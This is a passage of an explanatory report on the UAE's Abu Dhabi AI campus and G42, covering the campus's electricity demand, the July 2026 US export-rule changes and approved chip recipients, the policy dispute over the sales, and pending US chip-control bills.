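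Dispersal would limit what a single attack could destroy. If planners split the remaining 4 gigawatts equally between ten sites, for example, losing one would remove 400 megawatts. But each site would need its own power connection, cooling plant, guards and air defence, and American inspectors would have ten places to visit instead of one. Building underground would still leave part of the cooling system exposed, because the chips' heat has to reach the open air.

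Protecting data centres with concrete and interceptors may not be enough to keep foreign partners. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Western cloud companies would probably redistribute their networks to hedge against the risk. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, he warned that the Gulf's giant projects could end up as high-tech property with no servers if those companies didn't make long-term commitments. An adviser to data centre operators in the region said that local investors had not been deterred, while some international ones were waiting to see what happened.

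Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence. OpenAI, the most important partner, told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE. However, Al-Eqtisadiah reports that OpenAI has cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad, and that the Abu Dhabi project has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI has also removed the name from newer projects elsewhere, so the change does not necessarily mean that it has dropped its commitment to Abu Dhabi.

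### Electricity for 1 and 5 gigawatts

At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Running continuously at 5 gigawatts, it would use 43.8 terawatt-hours a year. If that is a quarter of the UAE's current use, the country uses about 175 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 20 gigawatts.

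On the same basis, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster would add about 5% to national demand, and its first 200 megawatts about 1%. If the full campus's 5 gigawatts covered only the computers, and cooling and electrical losses added another quarter, the campus would need 6.25 gigawatts, or about 31% of current demand. It would need less if the chips were often idle.

The headline of IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) continues with the word "Forecast". Without that word, it could be misread as meaning that one cluster will use more electricity than the whole UAE. One gigawatt is a twentieth of the country's average demand, so the comparison makes sense only if the forecast was for something smaller, such as growth in demand over a few years. The item came from a press release service, so it deserves less weight than Zanon's figure.

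An extra 1% is unlikely to have delayed the first buildings, although a local grid connection can be late even where the country has plenty of power. Power supply is more likely to delay the later phases, because the campus would draw power day and night all year, including in summer, when air conditioning sharply raises the UAE's demand. Existing power stations have much less spare capacity in August than in January, and August is also when the data centres need the most cooling.

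The partners said in 2025 that the campus would use nuclear, solar and gas power. The country's only nuclear plant is Barakah, on Abu Dhabi's western coast. Its four reactors have a capacity of about 5.6 gigawatts and produce roughly 40 terawatt-hours a year, slightly less than the full campus would use. Homes and businesses already use that electricity, so if G42 bought all of it, the rest of the country would need another source.

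Solar power would be new supply, but running a data centre on it at night takes a lot of equipment. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, and the state's power buyer are building a project meant to deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. It combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Panels in the desert produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so these would average about 1.3 gigawatts, which leaves some margin for battery losses and hazy days. The batteries can supply 1 gigawatt for 19 hours, enough to last from one afternoon to the next morning.

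One such project could supply Stargate UAE's computers, but the full campus would need five. Until the others are built, gas plants would probably cover much of the shortfall, since they already generate most of the country's electricity and can run at any hour. Using gas would raise the campus's emissions and fuel bill.

Dispersal would change where the power has to go. Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah are at the opposite end of the country from Barakah. Fujairah has large gas-fired power plants, but a mountain site far from one would depend on long transmission lines, which are much harder to protect from drones than a building inside a mountain.

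## The July 2026 rule letting G42 buy chips without individual licences

On 10 July 2026, two months after the UAE's ambassador announced the first delivery of chips, BIS allowed G42 and Core42 to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence for each sale. Most other Emirati companies still need licences. The rule sets no limit on quantity, so the allowance of 35,000 GB300s no longer restricts how many chips G42 can buy. The permission ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. G42 has reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to American companies so that it can keep buying chips.

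### What a Country Group does

A Country Group is a list of countries that BIS treats alike for some purpose, and a country can belong to several groups. The groups help determine whether an exporter needs a licence to ship an item to a given country and, if so, whether a licence exception is available. A licence exception is a standing permission for sales that meet certain conditions. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns, such as chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missile technology (D:4). Group A:5 covers countries that qualify for the most generous exceptions, mostly close American allies.

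The UAE was in country groups D:3 and D:4, which closed off many licence exceptions. For example, BIS says in the Federal Register that an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone controlled as missile technology at an Emirati trade fair. BIS has now taken the UAE out of both groups, so the exporter can use that exception if it meets the other conditions. Americans can also support some Emirati missile and drone projects without the licence they previously needed.

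BIS has an exception for cybersecurity items, including software for breaking into computers, but it does not cover government users in Group D countries. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that Emirati government bodies now appear to qualify. This effect of the rule has had little attention, and BIS did not highlight it.

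Joining A:5 normally makes a country eligible for an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). The exception covers some military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power. The exporter must notify the recipient, get a certification from it and keep records. The separate State Department rules on weapons exports have not changed, according to the law firm Steptoe.

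The UAE is an unusual member of A:5 because it belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls. India belonged to three of them when it joined A:5 in 2018. BIS dealt with the UAE's lack of membership by restricting STA there to recipients it has approved by name, so most Emirati companies cannot use STA, the main benefit of their country's new status.

### Why most buyers still need a licence for chips

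BIS had required licences for chip exports to the UAE only because the country was in group D:4. If the bureau had done nothing beyond moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5, suppliers could have sent GB300s to any ordinary Emirati company without a licence.

BIS kept the licence requirement for the weaker class of data-centre chips by adding the UAE to the regulation by name. For the top class, which includes the GB300, it relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the unrepealed AI Diffusion Rule, according to Covington, another law firm.

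The control on the UAE's most powerful chips therefore depends on the Diffusion Rule, which the administration has disavowed. If BIS repealed the rule without writing a new requirement for the UAE, unlisted Emirati companies might be able to buy GB300s freely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule and was focusing on new rulemaking, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

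BIS wrote the exemption for approved entities into the paragraph on weaker chips, but made no matching change to the paragraph on the top class. Covington concludes that the exemption covers both classes. This is almost certainly right, because the list of approved entities refers to both paragraphs and BIS's introduction to the rule also describes the exemption as covering both.

### The approved entities

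The list is Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations. It has three categories, and the permissions differ between them.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA for other items | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
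| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| Other companies, including MGX | No | No | Not applicable |

The government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations, or contractors and grantees of government agencies. So G42 could not keep its supply of chips after April just by working for a ministry.

The list of approved companies omits several organisations close to G42, including Khazna. BIS approved the American companies together with their subsidiaries, but the entry for G42 names only G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry. Khazna's absence may not matter if it only provides the building and power while G42 or OpenAI receives and runs the chips. If Khazna bought chips and ran them itself, its supplier would probably need a licence.

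The rule also does not name Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a large Cerebras customer in Abu Dhabi. The university might count as a government agency, but the rule does not define that term, so a supplier would be wise to ask BIS before shipping.

BIS left the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank. A note lets listed companies receive items at any of their UAE addresses, but its wording refers only to shipments under STA, which neither company can use. BIS probably meant the note to cover chips too, since it set no other limit on location. That reading would make it easier for G42 to spread its chips across the country if the UAE goes ahead with the dispersal plan that Reuters reported.

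Companies that want to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company. The rule does not mention the Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review ordinary licence applications. A company could therefore gain open-ended access to chips through a process with fewer formal participants than the review of a single sale.

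### Whether the chips are licence-free

Squire Patton Boggs disputes press accounts that chips, satellites and military goods can go to the UAE without a licence. The firm says the rule widens access to exceptions but does not remove licensing requirements. Morgan Lewis similarly concludes that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced computing items to the UAE.

Whether a chip export to the UAE needs an individual licence under the July 2026 rule depends on the recipient. BIS used the term "license-free" for the approved entities. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, accurately reported for Reuters that G42, Core42 and the American companies no longer needed licences for AI chips and servers. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis on a law and policy site, overstates the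 change when it describes the government as having lifted restrictions on chip exports to the UAE as a whole.

Squire Patton Boggs is right about the UAE but less precise about the chips. The licence requirement does not apply to chip sales to an approved entity, so G42 does not receive its chips under a licence exception and does not have to meet the conditions of licence exception STA, such as the recipient's certification. The firm also says that an unlisted Emirati company "gains nothing" from the new status. That is true of chips and STA, but such a company could still benefit from the UAE's removal from Country Group D:4, for example when importing a drone for a trade fair.

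Exporters that don't need a licence must still follow Part 744 of the regulations, which restricts sales to certain users and for certain uses, and must keep records for five years. A supplier sending chips from the United States also files shipment details in the government's Automated Export System. A rack assembled in Taiwan and sent directly to Abu Dhabi would not normally appear in that system, so American officials may find it harder to count G42's chips than when each sale needed a licence.

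The larger loss is that officials can no longer set conditions through individual licences. Just Security argues that the rule removes the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, because the government had imposed them through licences that no longer apply. This is largely right for new shipments, but chips that G42 received under the earlier licences presumably remain subject to their terms. BIS does not mention G42's Regulated Technology Environment or its planned monitoring system in the rule.

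Some protection against Chinese use remains. A supplier still needs a licence to send these chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is based. It may also need one if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Neither restriction clearly covers a Chinese retailer that rents time on G42's chips to run a shopping assistant. If BIS found out about such a rental, it could respond by withdrawing G42's approval.

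### A shipment to Core42, and the same shipment to Aleria

A hundred GB300 racks contain 7,200 AI chips and would draw about 14 megawatts. Sending them to Core42 under the November 2025 approval would have used up about a fifth of G42's allowance.

The supplier first classifies the racks. A GB300 chip has a total processing performance of about 40,000, more than eight times the threshold for the top controlled class. Sending such chips to the UAE requires a licence unless every relevant recipient is on the list.

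The supplier then has to identify the ultimate consignee (the main party receiving the goods abroad) and every end user. If Core42 will receive the racks and run them itself, it is both the ultimate consignee and the end user, and no licence is needed. Nor is one needed if Core42 shares the racks with OpenAI, another approved entity. The supplier still checks for prohibited uses and users, and for signs that Core42 might pass the equipment to someone else.

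The July rule does not directly address whether Core42's cloud customers count as end users. If each of them did, Core42 could hardly sell computing to anybody outside the list. BIS has traditionally treated renting out computer time as a service, not an export of the computer, so a bank that uses the racks over a network probably does not count as an end user.

If the supplier wanted to send the same racks to Aleria, the Abu Dhabi company that ordered Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in March, it would have to apply for a licence and wait for the departments to review the application, because Aleria was not on the July list. Officials could limit the number of racks, set security conditions or refuse. Alternatively, Aleria could apply to join the list.

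Core42 could not solve Aleria's problem by buying the racks for it. Egan, Leiter and colleagues stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that exporters have to check the consignee and every end user, not just the purchaser. Core42 also could not import the racks for itself and sell them to Aleria later, because the licence requirement covers transfers within the UAE too.

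### Why the government changed the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives two main reasons for the rule: the UAE's status as a US Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The United States gave the UAE that status in September 2024, when India was the only other country to have it. In the rule, the bureau wrote that the UAE "played a key role" in the operation but did not describe that role.

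Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, appears to have made a similar argument. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that he and other Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the operation began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016.

BIS's other reasons were commercial and administrative. It called the UAE the United States' largest trading partner in the Middle East and a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade. It valued Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but did not separate money already spent from money promised. The UAE also reaffirmed its commitment to match its AI building programme with investments in American data centres.

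These reasons explain why Washington wanted to favour the UAE, but they are weak evidence that G42 can keep its chips secure. BIS will judge new applicants partly on their "compliance capabilities and track record". It published no such assessment of G42 or Core42, although it may have made one privately.

BIS estimated that the changes would cut licence applications by about 50 a year and save exporters $950, counting only the time spent filling in forms. Experts told the *Wall Street Journal* that the access to chips could be worth billions.

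BIS also wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that owns part of Khazna, for sending semiconductors and servers to the UAE. MGX is not an approved entity, so each sale would still need a licence. This statement is in BIS's introduction, outside the text that changes the regulations, so it binds the bureau less firmly than listing MGX as an approved entity would. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the decision because of possible national security risks.

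On 19 July, nine days after the rule took effect, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, publicly corrected what he considered inaccurate commentary about the UAE's new status. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports Core42's view that the decision would improve security. Core42 has an obvious interest in that view, and the rule adds no security requirements for the company.

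### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

In November 2025, the Commerce Department gave G42 and the Saudi company Humain equal allowances. Its statement did not include a Qatari company. The July rule ended the parity between G42 and Humain less than eight months later. It removed the UAE from D:4 but left Saudi Arabia and Qatar in it, and it created a list of approved recipients for the UAE alone.

Even the American companies on the list have different rights in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Microsoft, for example, can send a GB300 rack to its subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without a licence but would need one to send the same rack to Riyadh or Doha.

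However, Humain seems to have received its first chips sooner. According to Just Security, at least some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached it in December 2025, within about six weeks of the approval. The UAE did not announce its first delivery until May 2026. Humain's experience shows that a Gulf company with an equal allowance could get chips quickly, which made Xiao's January forecast reasonable. It also suggests that the approval process for Gulf sales does not by itself explain G42's wait. Just Security blames disputes within the Trump administration for holding up exports to the UAE, but does not say which agency delayed which shipment.

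Law firms disagree about whether other countries will get similar terms. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's arrangement to become the template for comparable partners, while Squire Patton Boggs finds nothing in the rule indicating that BIS plans to use it elsewhere. The rule's text supports Squire Patton Boggs's more cautious reading, although Saudi Arabia has an obvious reason to ask for similar terms.

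### What happens on 6 April 2027

G42 and Core42 received approval for 270 days from the date the rule took effect, and the rule gives the deadline as 6 April 2027. Law firms have reported other deadlines. Egan and colleagues put it at 10 April, and Morgan Lewis describes the approval as expiring 270 days after 6 April, which would be the start of 2028.

BIS's explanation of the deadline also differs from the binding text. In the rule's introduction, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their status. But under a note to the list, the approval expires automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS", and the note does not mention becoming American. On a literal reading of the note, G42 could complete a sale to American investors in March and still lose its approval in April if BIS published no notice. BIS could also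 extend the approval without any sale.

If G42 applies for an advisory opinion instead, BIS would need to receive the request by about 2 March to decide and notify the company before the deadline. That date leaves no time for questions or for adding an approved company to the list, which is a separate process, so G42 would be safer applying in January.

If the approval lapsed, G42's suppliers would again need individual licences. The rule does not require G42 to give up chips it has already received, but new racks, and probably replacements for failed chips, would need permission. G42 would also need to check before moving controlled equipment to another company in the UAE.

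Stargate UAE would be less exposed, because OpenAI and Oracle have their own approvals with no expiry date and could import chips and run them there even if G42 could not. G42's income from the site would then be mainly rent. BIS could still end the American companies' approvals by revising the list. The July rule was exempt from the usual requirement for public comment, and BIS could reverse it just as quickly.

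The deadline gives G42 a reason to buy early, but G42 has limited space for the chips. Khazna's first two buildings could hold about 103,000 GB300s if all their power reached the racks, and contractors were only preparing to build the next phase in December. G42 had 119 days left before the deadline when Khazna made its announcement on 8 December. It could buy more chips than it could install and store the rest, but those would lose value in storage.

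### Whether G42 will become an American company

BIS has not defined what it means to "become U.S. companies". It might look at where G42 is incorporated, where its headquarters are, who owns most of its shares or who controls its decisions. G42 could meet some of these tests without meeting others. For example, it could register a company in Delaware that Sheikh Tahnoon still owned, or sell 51% of its shares while he kept most of the votes. G42 has already separated ownership from control in its investment in Cerebras, where it kept its stake but gave up its votes to satisfy American officials.

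According to The Jerusalem Post, people familiar with the discussions told the *Wall Street Journal* in July that Emirati officials had indicated G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan described the same report more cautiously, saying G42 was considering selling "some" of its shares. Microsoft and Silver Lake already own some of G42, so only a majority sale would be a real change.

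Bloomberg reported in September that any sale was at an early stage. G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment on confidential discussions. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported separate exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. G42 could combine this fundraising with a majority sale, but it could also raise money by selling a minority stake, which would not make it American-owned.

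Setting up a new American company might be easier than selling the whole group. It could own the controlled chips while Sheikh Tahnoon kept G42's health, energy and government businesses. But BIS approved Group 42 Holding and Core42 by name, so a new company would need its own approval unless it counted as a subsidiary of one of the eight American companies. Officials would also want to know who really ran it, particularly if its staff, buildings and customers all came from G42.

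A majority sale would be difficult for the UAE too. G42 handles government work, and its chairman is the country's national security adviser. American owners might satisfy Washington but worry government customers who chose G42 to keep their data under Emirati control. US law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

American ownership would protect G42 less than TNW suggests. TNW argues that it is the only structure that would not need renewing, and compares it to turning a licence into a property right. If BIS treated G42 like the eight American companies, G42's approval would have no expiry date, but it would still depend on a list that officials can change. The sale would also be much harder to undo than the approval. If G42 sold a majority stake and BIS later removed it from the list, Sheikh Tahnoon would have given up ownership without securing the chips.

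## The dispute over selling advanced chips to the UAE

The White House, Nvidia and the UAE government argue that the United States gains when Gulf money and energy go into data centres that run on American chips. Critics in Congress and at Washington think tanks worry about moving strategic computing power to an authoritarian state that trades heavily with China. Senate Democrats also want hearings on whether Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business influenced US policy. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. The bills mainly concern China, but one would require security checks on advanced chips sent to any foreign country, including the UAE.

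### The case for the sales

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive argued that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026). The argument depends on the difficulty of switching suppliers, because programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software take time and money to move to another maker's chips. If Huawei supplies a country first, that country faces the same difficulty in switching away from Huawei.

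In his January memo, Soliman calls the contest with China a "compute marathon", in which the country with the most computing power will have the most capable AI. He argues that the United States must build with partners overseas to stay ahead. He also hopes that other countries in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia will copy the G42 and Humain deals and choose American equipment over Chinese.

White House adviser David Sacks made a similar case in Davos. According to G42's summary of his remarks about the company, he stressed the value of trusted partners that can supply gigawatts of power and run AI on American technology.

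Emirati officials present the partnership as a decision to side with the United States. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," Ambassador Al Otaiba said when he announced the first chip delivery in May, according to The National. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised G42's monitoring plan, reminded Congress that the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

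The size of that pledge is open to doubt because it nearly equals the $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth that Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly oversees, according to CSIS. The UAE could hardly move that much into one country in ten years without selling most of what those funds own elsewhere, so the total probably includes borrowed money or investments the UAE would have made anyway. But some of the money is going into American computing. In January 2025, OpenAI named MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, as one of the first four equity investors in its $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States.

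### Whether chips tie the UAE to Washington

The Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would accept demanding conditions to get the best technology. According to CSIS, officials hoped to win over "swing states", countries that had not chosen between the United States and China, by attaching those conditions to export licences. The United States could offer chips, AI models and cloud services together, which China could not match at scale.

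G42's removal of its Huawei equipment is the best evidence that this worked. The UAE also has a strong economic reason to avoid offending the United States. Government strategists told the CSIS researchers that they wanted AI to provide 20% of the country's non-oil economy by 2031, and that would depend on American chips.

Outside AI, the UAE's ties to China have grown. The Emirati government estimates that non-oil trade between the two countries reached $82 billion in 2023, 34% more than in 2021. CSIS found that the UAE was still working closely with China on 5G networks, drones and other military technologies. Al Otaiba's claim that his country is "all in on American tech" is therefore too broad, unless Emirati companies have moved away from Chinese technology since CSIS wrote. The claim fits G42 better than it fits e&, the state telecoms group, which was still signing agreements with Huawei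 in 2024.

China's inability to supply enough chips also weakens the argument that refusing the UAE would have driven it to Huawei. In 2025 the UAE had no equally good alternative to American chips, so Washington could have waited longer or asked for more. Supporters of the sales can reply that this advantage will not last. If Chinese chips improve in a few years, having UAE engineers already trained on American systems will help American companies.

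The US government gave up some of this leverage in July 2026, when it exempted G42 from the individual licences that officials had attached their conditions to. But G42's approval expires in April 2027, which still gives officials strong leverage in the short term.

### Whether the sales cost the United States computing power

One objection to the sales is that chips are scarce, so every GB300 in Abu Dhabi is one that an American data centre can't use. Huang accepts part of this objection, telling senators that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than any other country. He did not explain how Nvidia would guarantee that when foreign and American buyers want the same chips.

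The strength of the objection depends on whether chips or electricity limit data center construction in the United States. If chips are the limit, a sale to G42 takes computing power away from an American buyer. If electricity is the limit, the same chip might sit in an American warehouse waiting for a grid connection, and sending it to Abu Dhabi adds to the computing power that American companies can use. CSIS warns that the United States could lose its lead if it cannot expand its AI and energy infrastructure fast enough, but also says the country should not "offshore its advantage too quickly".

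Events in 2026 did not support the energy argument. The UAE had enough electricity for the campus's first phase, but the buildings were not ready to use it when the first chips arrived in May.

G42's original allowance, equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, was small by American standards. In November 2024 Elon Musk's xAI reportedly raised $6 billion to buy 100,000 H100s for one supercomputer. Losing G42's chips would hardly have changed the balance between the United States and China.

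The full 5-gigawatt campus would matter much more. Filled with GB300s, it would provide as much computing as about 6.4 million H100s. It would cost about $190 billion to build at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the first phase. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together expected to spend over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025 alone, so even the full campus would be much smaller than the American build-out over the same years, though still large enough for the US government to care who controlled it.

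American companies are due to operate much of that capacity. Supporters can fairly say that OpenAI does not lose a chip by running it in Abu Dhabi, but the chips would be under Emirati law and within range of Iranian missiles. The UAE has promised to match what it builds at home with investment in American data centres, which would offset some of the loss if it keeps the promise. Neither government has published figures that would let outsiders check.

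### Surveillance and Emirati leverage

CSIS describes the UAE as a "nondemocratic country with strong ties to China". *Wired*'s investigation of DarkMatter, much of which G42 reportedly absorbed, implicated the Emirati government as well as the company in hacking and surveillance.

The UAE could do much of this without GB300s, because software that breaks into phones or recognises faces runs on far weaker machines. But large language models could make surveillance more thorough. A security service that intercepts millions of messages has too few analysts to read them all, but a model could translate and summarise every one. The campus is meant to provide this kind of inference cheaply.

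The US government has done little publicly to prevent such use. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 reportedly bars surveillance, but it covers only Microsoft's own services and chips. The July 2026 rule allowed Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced chips without individual licences. *Wired*'s evidence concerns DarkMatter's past and does not show that anyone has misused the chips licensed in 2025, but it is a good reason for outsiders to check Emirati officials' assurances about human rights.

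Hosting American companies could also give the UAE leverage over them. If OpenAI came to rely on Stargate UAE, Emirati officials could press it by delaying permits, raising the price of power or demanding access to customers' data. MGX already has a stake in two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Using such pressure would badly hurt the UAE too, because a data centre without American models, customers and replacement chips would be worth much less. OpenAI's dependence will also stay limited as long as most of its computing is elsewhere.

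In the CSIS paper, a foreign official says Sheikh Tahnoon believes AI will soon be able to do any human job and will revolutionise national security as well as the economy. If Tahnoon is right, these chips are worth far more than their price, and selling them is a bigger concession than an ordinary export.

### Whether Washington could reverse the sales

The US government can stop future shipments but cannot easily recover racks that are already installed. Critics therefore see each delivery as a permanent transfer of power in exchange for promises the UAE could later break.

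Chips age, which makes the transfer less permanent. If the US cut off supply, the harm to G42 would grow each year, because it would soon be renting out old chips while its competitors offered new ones, and it could struggle to replace any that failed. But the old chips would still run existing models, so a cut-off would not end any misuse.

BIS could withdraw G42's approval as quickly as it granted it, but the political obstacles may be greater than the legal ones. By the time it considered doing so, Oracle, OpenAI and Nvidia might have billions of dollars at stake in Abu Dhabi, and the US military would still want Emirati help against Iran. Officials would probably hesitate to act on any breach that was not flagrant. They have the most freedom to act before the campus fills up, which is a good reason to settle the security terms before extending G42's approval in April 2027.

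### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

Two financial dealings connect Abu Dhabi with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family. The first is MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. MGX paid with USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, according to ChinaTechNews. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, in this case one dollar. The issuer usually puts the money into safe assets such as US Treasury bills and keeps the interest. At 4%, for example, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. The payment also brought USD1 a major source of business when it was new and few people were using it.

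The other dealing gave Emirati investors a share of World Liberty itself. At the end of January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of the company for $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, so he also stood to gain from American decisions on chips.

World Liberty denied that the purchase had anything to do with the administration's actions on chips. Trump told reporters that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. The White House has said that he takes no part in business deals that would conflict with his duties.

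Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, called the July 2026 export rule a "corrupt deal". Citing the president's financial disclosure, she said he had made $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency in a year, including $263 million in connection with the World Liberty stake. She demanded that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify about the rule. She and other Senate Democrats also called for hearings on whether the investments had influenced decisions on chips, arms sales and other policies that benefited the UAE.

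The order of events explains the suspicion. The reported purchase came two months before Sheikh Tahnoon met Trump and asked for easier access to chips. World Liberty announced MGX's use of USD1 on 1 May 2025, two weeks before the two presidents unveiled the campus. BIS approved G42's chips in November. In July 2026 it stopped requiring G42 to obtain individual licences and promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX.

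That sequence does not prove that the money influenced the decisions. G42 waited ten months after the reported purchase for its first approval under Trump, and American companies received theirs first. Humain got the same allowance on the same day as G42, which suggests the approval was part of a wider Gulf policy. Such a policy is a weaker explanation for the July rule, which favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia and mentioned MGX by name. But the war with Iran gave the administration another reason to reward the UAE, and MGX is an important investor in American AI.

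ChinaTechNews correctly reports that the rule contains no evidence that the World Liberty dealings influenced the Commerce Department, but officials would be very unlikely to record such a motive in a regulation. Internal messages or testimony from the rule's drafters would be much better evidence. Even without proof of influence, the conflict of interest is real, because the president's family profited from a business partner whose companies needed decisions from his administration.

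The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily at a hearing on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The hearing is about Nvidia chips in China, but Warren sits on the committee and could ask him about the UAE.

### The AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts

Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Congress has little direct power over individual sales because the executive branch grants export licences. But Congress can change the law that the executive branch applies. Three bills would do so, and two of them could affect G42.

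The AI Overwatch Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks champions, would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced-chip sales, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That power would be of little use against G42 while the company can buy chips without licences. It could matter if G42's approval lapsed in April, depending on whether the final text covers the UAE.

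Another part of the act concerns Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. This could close the gap the July rule left for ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese companies. G42 would still have to find out who its customers really were.

The Chip Security Act would affect the UAE most directly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version, from March 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism would have to include a reliable way to check whether a chip had been diverted. Because the requirement applies to exports in general, it would cover G42's new chips even when they needed no licence.

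Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and that the options include location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site, so it need not be a tracking device. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could move incriminating items off the site before inspectors arrived. She wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

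The deadline also leaves G42 plenty of time. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement, almost nine months after G42's current approval expires. The quoted wording applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of chips, so it may not cover racks that G42 has already installed and does not move. G42 says its planned monitoring system will verify where its chips are, which might satisfy the act if the system works.

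The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The UAE does not make advanced chips, so the act would affect it only indirectly. If the act slowed Chinese chipmakers, the UAE would wait longer for a Chinese alternative to American chips, which would prolong Washington's bargaining power.

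In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add all three measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors often attach measures that might fail alone. By mid-October, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

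Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader whose agreement the sponsors needed. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 4 December, Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills and might release the text within days. Both chambers still had to vote on the text, and the President could veto it.

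The administration has shown little interest in more controls. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States did not need further restrictions on older Nvidia chips for China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act's ban covers newer chips, so his remark is not opposition to the bill.

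### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

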